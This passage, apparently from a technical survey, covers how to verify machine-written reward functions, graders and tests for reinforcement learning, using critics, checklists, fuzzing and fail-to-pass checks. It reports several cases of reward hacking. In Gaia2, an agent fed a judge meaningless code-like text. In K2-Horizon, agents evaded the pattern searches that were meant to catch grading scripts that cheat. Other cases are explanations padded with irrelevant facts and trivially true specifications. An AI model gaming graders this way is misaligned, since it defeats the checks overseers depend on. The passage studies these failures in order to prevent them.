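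The DoorKey function would also pass a much longer trial, such as one in which a simulated agent pushes against a wall for 640 steps, the default episode limit on this grid. Every call would return a finite reward of 0.02, the results would be repeatable, and the function would change nothing it should not. An execution check does not compare these rewards with the task, so it would miss the bonus for pushing against a wall.

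## Reviewing the meaning of the code

A careful reader could spot the fault in the DoorKey function's forward bonus without running the code. But a generator may write dozens of functions for one task, and reading them all by hand is slow. Several systems therefore use a second language model call to review them.

### A second call as critic

Li and colleagues built such a review into their Minecraft system. Their generator begins each reward function with comments that explain its reasoning, such as how the agent might fail. A separate call to the same model, GPT-4, acts as a *critic*. It receives the code, the task description, facts about the game and the rules for writing rewards, and checks whether the code does what the comments describe, follows the rules and fits the facts. If the critic rejects the function, it writes a critique and the generator revises the code, for up to three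 rounds. In the published pseudocode, a function that fails the third review gets one more revision and then goes to training, so the final version may never have passed a review.

The critic can catch a wrong word in the code. Suppose the agent keeps dying in lava, and the generator adds a penalty for going near "magma". The code runs, but lava never triggers the penalty. Minecraft also has a block called magma, so a check on permitted names would accept the word. The critic can notice that the comment mentions lava but the code checks for magma.

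Li and colleagues measured the critic's effect on a task in which the agent searches underground for diamonds. They also tested an *analyser*, a model call made after training to suggest changes to the reward based on records of failed attempts.

| Components | Success | Deaths | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Generator and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
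| Generator and analyser | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

The critic raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points without the analyser and by 2.1 points with it, perhaps because the two correct some of the same faults. The results do not include the variation across repeated runs, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also cover only the trained agents' performance, so they do not show how many faulty functions the critic caught or how many sound ones it rejected.

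Some faults became apparent only after training. One agent walked back and forth to collect a reward for moving. After a later revision penalised the sight of lava, the agent learned to look up or down to keep the lava out of view. One of the published functions for this task still has a comment about being "close to lava" above code that applies the penalty whenever lava is visible, at distances of up to 64 metres. The critic was meant to find such mismatches between comment and code.

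### Changing the plan to fit the code

In *RF-Agent*, the generator also writes a short design idea before the code. The code may not match this idea, because the generator made a mistake or had to repair the code after a crash. Once the function runs, another model call rewrites the idea to describe the current code. Later steps build new functions from these stored ideas, so an inaccurate description could misdirect them.

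This step rewrites the plan to match the code, but it does not check for faults. Suppose the plan for DoorKey was to reward the agent for entering new squares, but the generator wrote a bonus for forward commands instead. The mismatch would be evidence of an error, and rewriting the plan to describe the forward bonus would remove that evidence.

Removing the rewriting step lowered the score by 4% on a task where a four-legged robot runs forward (from 6.22 to 5.94) and by 17% on one where a robot hand turns an object (from 22.52 to 18.55). The first drop is well within the standard deviation between training runs (0.90). The second is about twice the standard deviation for its task. Accurate descriptions may therefore help the search on harder tasks, but the experiment does not test whether they help anyone find faults.

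RF-Agent also has a step called *self-verify*, in which the model imagines how an expert would perform the task, then rates from −1 to 1 how well the reward function matches that behaviour. The rating helps the search choose which function to develop next, which is useful on hard tasks, where the first policies may all score close to zero. It has less influence as the search goes on. It does not decide whether a function is accepted, since the system has already trained a policy on the function by then. The paper reports that self-verify benefits the search, but it does not test whether the ratings distinguish sound functions from faulty ones.

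### Disagreement between samples

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, takes a different approach. The system, CoUR, has a language model write several versions of each term in a reward function and measures how much they differ. The uncertainty of a term $R_i$ is

$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max\big(S_{\text{text}}(R_i),\, S_{\text{semantic}}(R_i)\big).$$

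$S_{\text{text}}$ measures how similar the versions are as strings of characters. $S_{\text{semantic}}$ compares numerical representations of their meaning produced by CodeBERT, a model trained on code. When $U$ is high, the language model writes alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one.

Disagreement can reveal an ambiguous task description, but agreement is weak evidence that the code is right. For example, if every version of the DoorKey function contained the forward bonus, the bonus's uncertainty would be close to zero. The formula can also miss real disagreement because it uses the larger of the two similarities. The lines `shaped += 0.02` and `shaped -= 0.02` differ in one of 14 characters. Their textual similarity is about 0.93 by the usual measure of edit distance, so $U$ is at most 0.07, even though one line rewards the behaviour and the other penalises it.

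In an ablation, CoUR reached the same performance with 20% fewer training iterations on average when it used the uncertainty score. Mo does not report how many faults the score identified, so the result is evidence that the score speeds up the search, but it does not show whether review became more accurate.

### Code, plan and task

A reward function can fail to carry out its stated plan, or it can correctly carry out a bad plan. The forward bonus in DoorKey could be either kind of fault, depending on the comment above it. If the comment is "reward the agent for reaching new squares", the code does not do what the comment describes, and a critic can find the mismatch. If the comment is "reward forward moves to encourage exploration", the code matches the plan, but the plan is faulty.

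Li and colleagues' critic would probably miss the second kind. Its prompt includes the task description but explicitly exempts the critic from checking whether the reward function meets that description. This may be because shaping rewards deliberately include things the description does not mention, so a strict comparison would raise many false alarms. RF-Agent's self-verify step does compare the function with the task, but only by using the model's own account of how an expert would behave.

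Comparing code with its stated purpose is still worthwhile, because good training results can hide a mismatch. *RF-Agent* prints some of the best functions that different methods found for the running robot. One of them defines a `target_closeness_reward` as `prev_potentials - potentials`. In the simulator's code, the potential is the negative distance to the target divided by the length of a time step, so it rises as the robot approaches. The term is therefore negative when the robot gets closer, the opposite of what its name suggests. The robot presumably ran well anyway because a separate reward for forward speed outweighed this term. A reviewer with access to the simulator's code could have found the mismatch.

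### When the reviewer shares the mistake

Review is most useful when the reviewer's mistakes differ from the generator's. However, the reviewer and generator are often the same model, as in the Minecraft system, and work from the same description of the environment. If that description does not explain MiniGrid's numbered actions, both may mistake action 0, a left turn, for a step upwards. The generator's comments in the code can also lead the reviewer to accept the generator's interpretation.

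A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the generator misreads a requirement with probability $g$ and the reviewer misreads it with probability $v$. Assume that any misreading by the generator makes the function faulty, and that the reviewer catches the fault unless it misreads the requirement too. The probability of a missed fault is then

$$P(\text{both misread}) = gv + \rho\sqrt{g(1-g)\,v(1-v)},$$

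where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each misreads 20% of requirements, the generator writes 20 faulty functions in every 100, and the review has these results:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Faulty functions missed | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20 | 0% |

The reviewer's overall reliability is the same in all three rows, and only the overlap between its errors and the generator's changes. A test on functions from another source could therefore make a reviewer look much better at checking its own model's work than it is. Researchers have measured error rates for models that judge tests, but none of these three papers measures the overlap for reward code.

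More rounds of review help less than they would if each round's errors were independent. With independent errors, a second reviewer would reduce the four missed faults to about one, but a second call to the same model with the same prompt may repeat the first one's mistake. Using a different model should help, as should hiding the generator's comments until the reviewer has written its own account of what the code rewards. Neither change would help if the task description is wrong, as it seems to be for the door tasks whose descriptions contradict their metrics.

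### Eight sanity checks

Specific questions may work better than a general request to review the code. Wang and colleagues found that describing common failure types in the prompt, without diagnosing the particular function, reproduced much of the improvement in their revised rewards. A reviewer can also calculate the answers to some questions, which leaves less to judgement.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist of eight sanity checks for reward functions written by people and applies it to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. It examines ten of these in detail, usually with help from their authors. Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

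| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of behaving, with no assurance that this is harmless | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | The reward prefers a trajectory that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
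| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained policy behaves badly in a way the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, but one car stayed in the centre of the track when a better path was available |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent performed well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
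| 8. Incomplete specification | The publication omits details such as the discount factor or when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

The first check follows a common rule in reinforcement learning, to reward the outcome rather than a particular way of achieving it. One of the driving rewards penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied ten publications closely, and eight of them used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe, meaning that it leaves the best policies unchanged.

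For the second check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. By their account, it subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, as much as it gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, they estimated a return of 501 for the car that crashes and 0 for the parked car.

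A plausible plan can fail this check even when the code implements it correctly. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to the share of its route it completes. A service that always drops passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes. The same problem can affect graders that give partial credit. An agent that always completes half of a checklist gets the same average score as one that completes the whole list half the time.

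### How much safe driving is worth one crash

Two of the nine rewards passed the second check, because they preferred staying parked to crashing. The third check measures how strong that preference is. It compares the certain result of staying parked with a gamble: the car completes its trip with probability $p$ and crashes halfway with probability $1-p$. At the *indifference point*, the two have the same expected return:

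$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 at every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. They added up the rewards without discounting:

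- A successful crossing takes 20 steps, for a return of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps, for a return of −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A parked car waits for 100 steps, for a return of −1.

The indifference point is therefore

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

At this point there are $p/(1-p) \approx 5.06$ successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing covers about 0.02 km, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half of that, so the car drives

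$$(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 \approx 0.11 \text{ km}$$

per collision. This reward function prefers driving to staying parked as long as the car goes more than about 110 metres between crashes.

The most cautious of the nine rewards had an indifference point of about one crash per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but more accurate figures are unlikely to close the gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

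A simple remedy is to increase the collision penalty. For the intersection reward to require about 2,000 km between crashes, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. The best option for a car that is just learning to drive might then be never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Either way, they argue, the true reward should express the risk people would accept, whatever the learner's current ability.

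### Judging the reward apart from the learner

This argument reflects the paper's broader principle that people should evaluate a reward function independently of any learning algorithm. The reward function is part of the problem, and the algorithm is one attempt to solve it. Designers who adjust the reward until a particular algorithm performs well may overfit it to that algorithm and to the length of their test runs. The reward may then work badly with another algorithm or with longer training, and it would give the original algorithm an unfair advantage in any comparison.

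A trained policy can also give misleading evidence about the reward. If a car crashes often, the reward may tolerate crashes, or the algorithm may have failed to learn what the reward encourages. Calculating the returns of a few chosen trajectories avoids this ambiguity.

Knox and colleagues make two exceptions. Designers may use training results to adjust a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of the solution. They may also change the true reward if watching the agent teaches them something about what they want.

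The first exception matters for machine-generated rewards, which often exist mainly to make learning easier. A purely independent review would approve DoorKey's built-in reward, even though agents trained on it alone rarely reached the goal. Systems such as Eureka and RF-Agent automate trial and error by training a policy on each reward function and keeping the functions that score well. The seventh check would flag all such systems. That warning is reasonable if the resulting function is presented as a definition of the task, but less so if it is treated as shaping and the policies are judged by a separate, trustworthy metric.

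### The checklist and the DoorKey function

The DoorKey function fails the first check because none of its three bonuses follows a method known to be safe. However, the function would still fail without its forward bonus, so the check is too broad to identify that bonus as the cause of the problem. Wang and colleagues offer a more specific test, which is to look for rewards given at every step, because these can favour longer episodes.

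The second check should catch the fault. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 40 steps, 25 of them forward. It earns about 0.94 from the built-in reward, 0.4 for the key and the door, and 0.5 from the forward bonus, for a total of 1.84. Another agent pushes against a wall for all 640 steps and earns 640 × 0.02 = 12.8. Anyone who knows the task would prefer the first agent, but the second gets about seven times the return. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ narrows the gap, but the second agent still earns more.

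The fourth check would find the same fault later, once a trained agent had started walking in circles. The third check has little to test, because DoorKey has no accident comparable to a car crash. The eighth check is useful because the code alone does not determine the size of the problem. The total forward bonus also depends on the discount factor and the episode limit, which do not appear in the function.

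The second check exposes a faulty reward function only if the reviewer picks a pair of trajectories that the function ranks wrongly. Knox and colleagues compared a crash with doing nothing, which suits driving. In DoorKey, an agent that does nothing useful might turn on the spot for the whole episode and earn 0. The function correctly ranks this below the successful run, which earns 1.84, so a reviewer who made only this comparison would pass the function.

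## Trying inputs whose correct score is known

Programmers usually test a function by choosing an input, writing down the output it should give, and comparing that with the actual output. This is called *functional testing*, and it works on a reward function whenever the tester knows what some inputs should score. The expected score has to come from the task, because a score worked out from the code would match the output even if the code were wrong.

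For a grader, the expected score is often clear, because a right answer should pass and a wrong one should fail. For a shaping reward it usually isn't. Nothing in the rules of DoorKey implies that picking up the key is worth 0.2 rather than 0.3. A tester can still set limits on the score, such as that a move with no effect should earn nothing:

| Test | Required reward | Actual reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
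| Turn left | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Pick up the key for the first time | More than 0 | 0.2 | Pass |
| Turn left while still holding that key | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Move forward, with the agent's position unchanged | 0 | 0.02 | Fail |

The last test exposes the forward bonus in a few milliseconds, but only if the tester thinks to try a move that has no effect.

### Tests from the model that wrote the reward

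In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes reward functions for a robot arm that moves cubes around a table. Once a function runs without errors, the system gives the model the code and prompts it to write a functional test. For the reward value, the prompt instructs the model to check only whether it is "positive (>=0) or negative (<=0)". Zero satisfies both conditions, so a function that always returned a reward of 0 would pass every such test. Each generated function also returns a success flag, which the test compares with exactly 1 or 0.

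The published example of a generated test does not follow the instruction about signs. It requires exact rewards, such as −0.4871 for a cube far from its target, 0.15 when the cubes are close to the target, and 0 when they are at it. A reward function that passed this test would give a higher reward near the target than at it, so a function that gave its highest reward at the target would fail.

When a model writes a test for its own code, the test may repeat the code's mistakes, as a self-review may. For example, a test based on the DoorKey function might require a positive reward for moving forward, and the faulty function would pass. Passing a self-written test therefore shows mainly that the model's test and code agree, though such a test can still catch slips such as a reversed sign. Writing the expected scores from the task description before looking at the code would be safer.

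Perez and colleagues do not report how many reward functions their tests rejected. They did use functional tests on the target positions that the model generated for nine tasks. At least three sets of positions did not match the task, including the set for pushing a cube 20 cm ahead of its current position. They measured the trained policies' success rates against the generated positions, so a policy could count as successful after moving the cube to the wrong place.

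### Fuzzing a faulty grader

*Fuzzing* tests software with large numbers of automatically altered inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to graders for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests, such as one to send an email) and short Python programs. For each kind of task, Ray wrote a loose grader with deliberate faults and a strict one without them. The loose arithmetic grader took the first number in the text as the answer. The loose tool-call grader checked that the required fields were present but not what they contained. The loose code grader ran only a few visible tests and accepted printed text in place of a returned value.

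A program then altered answers in ways that fixed whether each one was right or wrong, and both graders scored every answer. An answer that the loose grader accepts and the strict one rejects points to a particular missing check. Ray repeated this with ten random samples of the altered answers:

| Grader | Wrong answers per sample | Right answers per sample | Wrong answers accepted by the loose grader |
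|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 80 | 83.2% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% |

The strict graders accepted none of the wrong answers.

These percentages depend on the faults and the mix of test cases Ray chose, so they don't estimate how often real graders fail. For example, Ray lists eight kinds of alteration for tool calls, and the 86.9% rate is close to seven eighths, so it may mostly reflect how many of those kinds the loose grader let through.

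The repairs are more informative. Ray added checks to each loose grader one at a time and measured the share of wrong answers that it still accepted:

| Grader | Start | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3% | Marked final answer 23.3%, no contradictory answers 23.3%, tight numerical tolerance 0% |
| Tool calls | 87.4% | Tool name 74.8%, argument values 37.4%, no extra fields 24.8%, no duplicate fields 12.4%, exact format 0% |
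| Code | 55% | Exact return value 26%, hidden tests 0%, function name 0%, time limit 0% |

For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer removed most of the errors. The check for contradictory answers then removed none, but it might have removed some if Ray had added it first. The time limit also had no measured effect, because no false positives were left by then, but it is still necessary because a program that never finishes would stall training.

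Ray also ran two simple optimisers that repeatedly chose answer templates and favoured those that scored well. With the loose graders for mathematics and tool calls, the average reward rose to between 0.97 and 1.00, but the strict grader accepted only 15% to 18% of the same answers. With the strict graders, reward and correctness were bound to match because the same grader measured both. The comparison would also miss any fault that the strict and loose graders shared. Because the experiment used a fixed pool of templates, it does not show how quickly a language model would find the loose graders' faults.

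### What strictness costs

The tool-call and code samples contained no right answers, so a grader that rejected everything would have had a perfect score on them. In effect, one program did this. Ray ran some of the altered answers through three existing open-source validators:

| Validator | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
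| A final-answer checker based on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | None tested | 0 of 80 |

The jsonschema validator accepted no wrong tool calls because it could not read any of the inputs. Counting its 80 failures as correct rejections would make it look perfect.

In all ten of its errors, math-verify accepted an answer that mentioned the right value but did not present it as the final answer. Whether this is a fault depends on the format the task requires. The SymPy checker rejected all ten. It also reads fewer formats, which could lead it to reject right answers, but it rejected none of the 40 in this sample.

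*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports a much larger test. It started with 4,990 correct mathematical answers and rewrote them in 43 ways. A grader should accept rewrites that keep the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop, and reject those that change it, such as adding one to the answer. Nobody has to label the results by hand, so the method can produce many tests, and here it yielded 307,420 verdicts from four graders.

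The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two configurations of the math-verify library accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and they disagreed on about half of the pairs. In the default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections. Another grader accepted 87.3% and gave no verdict on the rest because it could not parse them, so its main problem was parsing the answers rather than comparing them.

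That grader also had a pattern of false positives that an average would not show. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was at least 10,000 and none when it was smaller. Its overall false-positive rate on these tests was 16%, the share of tests whose correct answer was that large.

Xin's percentages show that a grader needs tests on correct answers in many forms, but they are not the error rates a grader would have in training, because models do not produce all of these rewrites equally often. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a similar problem with geometry. In an audit of 1,200 cases, all six of the grader's false rejections involved surfaces with the right shape but a different mesh.

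### How the Gaia2 team tested its grader

The same method works on graders for longer tasks. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which AI agents use email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. Its grader compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence written by people, but ignores actions that only read information. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replies to, and a language model judges whether the wording of a message is equivalent. It also checks timing and order. Two actions that both depend on a third must come after it, but can come in either order.

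Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, altered correct sequences in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked the grader's verdicts. For example, swapping two independent actions keeps a sequence valid under the grader's rules, but replying to the wrong email does not. These tests are quick to run after every change to the grader. But as Froger and colleagues point out, the tests cover only behaviour that the designers anticipated, and the altered sequences may not resemble what agents do.

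The team therefore also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The grader accepted 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. When a language model judged each whole run from a list of the same criteria, only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless exposed a fault in an early version of the grader. In search tasks, the only action the grader examines is the agent's final message. During training, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex, code-like text that contained no useful information, and the language model that judged the wording accepted it. The team added a general check on message style, which stopped the behaviour in later training runs.

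Froger and colleagues do not say whether they tested that early version with altered sequences before training, so this episode does not prove that the tests missed the fault. But changing the order or details of correct actions would probably not produce a message like that.

### How much a clean test establishes

Suppose a grader makes no errors in $n$ tests. If its true error rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

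$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The upper bound on the error rate is about 1% after 300 tests without an error and about 0.1% after 3,000. It applies to the false-positive rate only if all $n$ tests use wrong answers, because a right answer cannot produce a false positive.

The tests must also be independent, but tests on answers to the same question often are not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight answers to the same question. The usual correction for grouped samples then divides the number of tests by 1 + 7 × 0.53 ≈ 4.7, so 800 tests, on eight answers to each of 100 questions, are worth about 170 independent tests. The upper bound rises from under 0.4% to almost 1.8%.

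Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of inputs tested. In Ray's test, math-verify accepted all 40 right answers, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on its rate of false rejections. In Xin's test, math-verify's default configuration rejected 20% of the answers that were equivalent to the correct one. The studies may have used different settings, but both results could be accurate for the same software because Xin's test included many more forms of the same answer.

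### Why training can defeat the bound

Training deliberately changes the inputs that a grader receives, by making high-scoring answers more common. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the untrained model gives the answer $y$ to some question, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the grader accepts that answer and 0 if it doesn't. A standard form of training balances reward against staying close to the original model. Its ideal result is

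$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong answers among them does not change. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rejected answers disappear and only the accepted ones remain.

Here are two invented questions on which the grader wrongly accepts the same small share of the untrained model's answers:

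| Question | Right answers before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 0.05% | 0.1% | 67% |

For the hard question, a test on 1,000 of the untrained model's answers would miss the fault 37% of the time. In those cases, the tester could correctly calculate an upper bound of 0.3% on the fault's rate among the untrained model's answers, but two thirds of the trained model's answers would still be wrong.

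Real training differs from this model because an update on one question also changes the answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this effect by training a tiny language model to multiply single digits. Their grader accepted one wrong answer to each question, so its false-positive rate was always the same. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training suppressed these errors, and the model reached 97% accuracy. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every question, accuracy averaged 84% but varied widely between runs. In another experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the grader led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Li, Pandey and Chen conclude that testers should look for mistakes that the grader accepts and the model already makes on many questions.

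In Egashira, Vero and colleagues' *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the graders' error rates changed greatly during training. They trained models on arithmetic with graders that were accurate except for one planted fault. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and the model stopped improving. Another grader allowed errors in only one direction, which halved the range of accepted answers. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse. With another fault, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero even though the grader's false-positive rate had been very low at first.

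A small initial error rate does not always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models to write short programs, graded by an existing set of tests with naturally occurring gaps. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps. A second group of models, trained with a much larger set of tests, scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks. Zhang had also sampled 16 answers to each task from the untrained model and identified those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These answers predicted which tasks would later produce the most false positives (rank correlation 0.80). The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models, or models trained for longer, might find gaps that these did not.

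Testers may be able to predict the type of failure more reliably than its size. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so every explanation had a known correct score. They prepared explanations of varying quality and measured how often different faulty graders scored the worse of two explanations higher. One grader checked that the explanation cited enough facts to justify the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time and, on average, scored explanations too highly.

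During training, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, as the team had predicted. The average score given by the faulty grader reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to 0.87. But in ten further comparisons with different software, models and settings, the loss from using the faulty grader was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiments. The team tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it.

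A grader's error rate can change during training, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring it on the model's own answers at both the start and the end. To show that the final false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 new wrong answers from the trained model, and the grader would have to reject all of them. The tester would also need a way to confirm that those answers are wrong that doesn't rely on the grader.

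## Checking machine-written tests against known solutions

When a coding model earns its reward by passing tests, the tests are the reward function. For a program $p$ and a test suite $T$,

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ passes every test in } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward doesn't reflect any behaviour that the tests leave out. Language models now write many test suites, because training needs thousands of tasks and public collections often have only a few tests per problem. A tester can check a machine-written test like any other grader, by running it on complete programs whose scores are already known.

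### The two-sided check

The tester runs each new test on a correct reference solution, which it must pass, and on a faulty program, which it must fail. If the task is to repair a bug, the code before the repair can serve as the faulty program. Engineers call a test *fail-to-pass* if it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

For the DoorKey reward function, the reference could be a version without the forward bonus, and the faulty program the version with it. Four tests that a language model might write give these results:

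| Test | Without the bonus (reference) | With the bonus (faulty) | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing against a wall earns 0 | Pass | Fail | Catches the fault |
| Picking up the key for the first time earns more than 0 | Pass | Pass | Misses this fault |
| The reward always equals the built-in reward | Fail | Fail | Rejects all shaping |
| Moving forward earns more than 0 | Fail | Pass | Rewards the fault |

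Checking only against the reference would keep the first two tests, and checking only against the faulty version would keep the first and the third. Either check alone would even keep a useless test, since a test with no conditions passes on every correct program and a test that always fails catches every faulty one.

It is hard to train a model to write tests that the reference solution passes and that also catch wrong programs. According to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), a reward that doesn't depend on the reference solution can lead to reward hacking, but one given only for complete counterexamples from the start is too sparse to learn from. The system therefore first rewards tests that the reference solution passes, then rewards tests that also catch wrong programs.

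A script can also pass both halves of the check without testing anything. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an agent that builds training tasks from real software projects and writes a grading script for each. Such a script could search the source files for the text of the repair, which would distinguish the old code from the new without running either. But it would reject a correct repair that was written differently, so SWE-Universe also requires the script to run the code.

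*K2-Horizon* (2026) calls the fail-to-pass check "deceptively easy" when the same agent writes both the environment and the grader. Its developers added pattern searches to catch scripts that look for the repair's files, compare the code with the reference repair, or discard the test command's result. Agents got around these searches with custom commands, so a language model now also reads each script and a record of its run.

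Even a genuine fail-to-pass test may not match the task's instructions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found tests of features unrelated to the written task, and tests that treated a typo in the original project as the expected output. The team built a model judge to find such mismatches. Against human labels, its F1 was 91% for judging whether the instructions were clear, but only 81% for judging whether the tests matched them.

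### Specifications that anything satisfies

The two halves have exact definitions in formal verification, where software tries to prove that a program meets a written specification. Let $P$ be the set of input–output pairs that a program can produce, and $S$ the set that a specification allows. The specification is *sound* if it allows everything the program can do ($P \subseteq S$), and *complete* if it allows only what the program can do ($S \subseteq P$).

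Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proves only soundness, meaning that the program satisfies the specification. The specification `ensures true` allows every output, so it passes for any program without describing what the program does. A model rewarded only for successful proofs could learn to write `ensures true` every time.

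To measure completeness, SpecRL runs the program on some inputs and then changes the outputs to ones the program could not have produced. A good specification should reject these altered input-output pairs. The program in the following example returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result for a non-empty list to be one of its elements.

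| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Allows | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Allows | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Allows | Allows |

The verifier can prove both specifications, but the weak one rejects a quarter of the altered pairs and the stronger one rejects three quarters. SpecRL gives 0.05 for readable output, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 for a successful proof, and up to 0.50 for the share of altered pairs rejected. Under this formula, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but could not be proved would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give obviously empty specifications a score of zero.

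They also removed each half of the check in turn, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both halves, the model's specifications rejected 22.2% of the altered pairs on average. This fell to 19.1% without the altered pairs in the reward. It rose to 29.4% without the proof requirement, but the verifier could then prove less than 1.7% of the specifications, the share it could prove before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected the program's real behaviour as well as wrong outputs.

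Completeness here is measured against the program, so a specification with a perfect score for a faulty program would describe the program's faults exactly. Specifications that come with a dataset can also be weak. In one of the paper's examples, a search function reports whether it found an item, but the dataset's specification applies only when the answer is yes, and it rejected only two of eight altered pairs.

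### Building tests from the reference solution

Using the reference solution's own outputs as the expected outputs guarantees the first half of the check, that the reference passes the tests. In *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes one program that generates inputs for a programming-contest problem and another that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's limits. The system then runs the reference solution on the valid inputs and records its outputs.

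For the second half, models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill by writing faulty solutions, some that give wrong answers and others that are too slow. Themis uses these solutions to choose a smaller set of tests for training, since running every test on every attempt would take a lot of compute.

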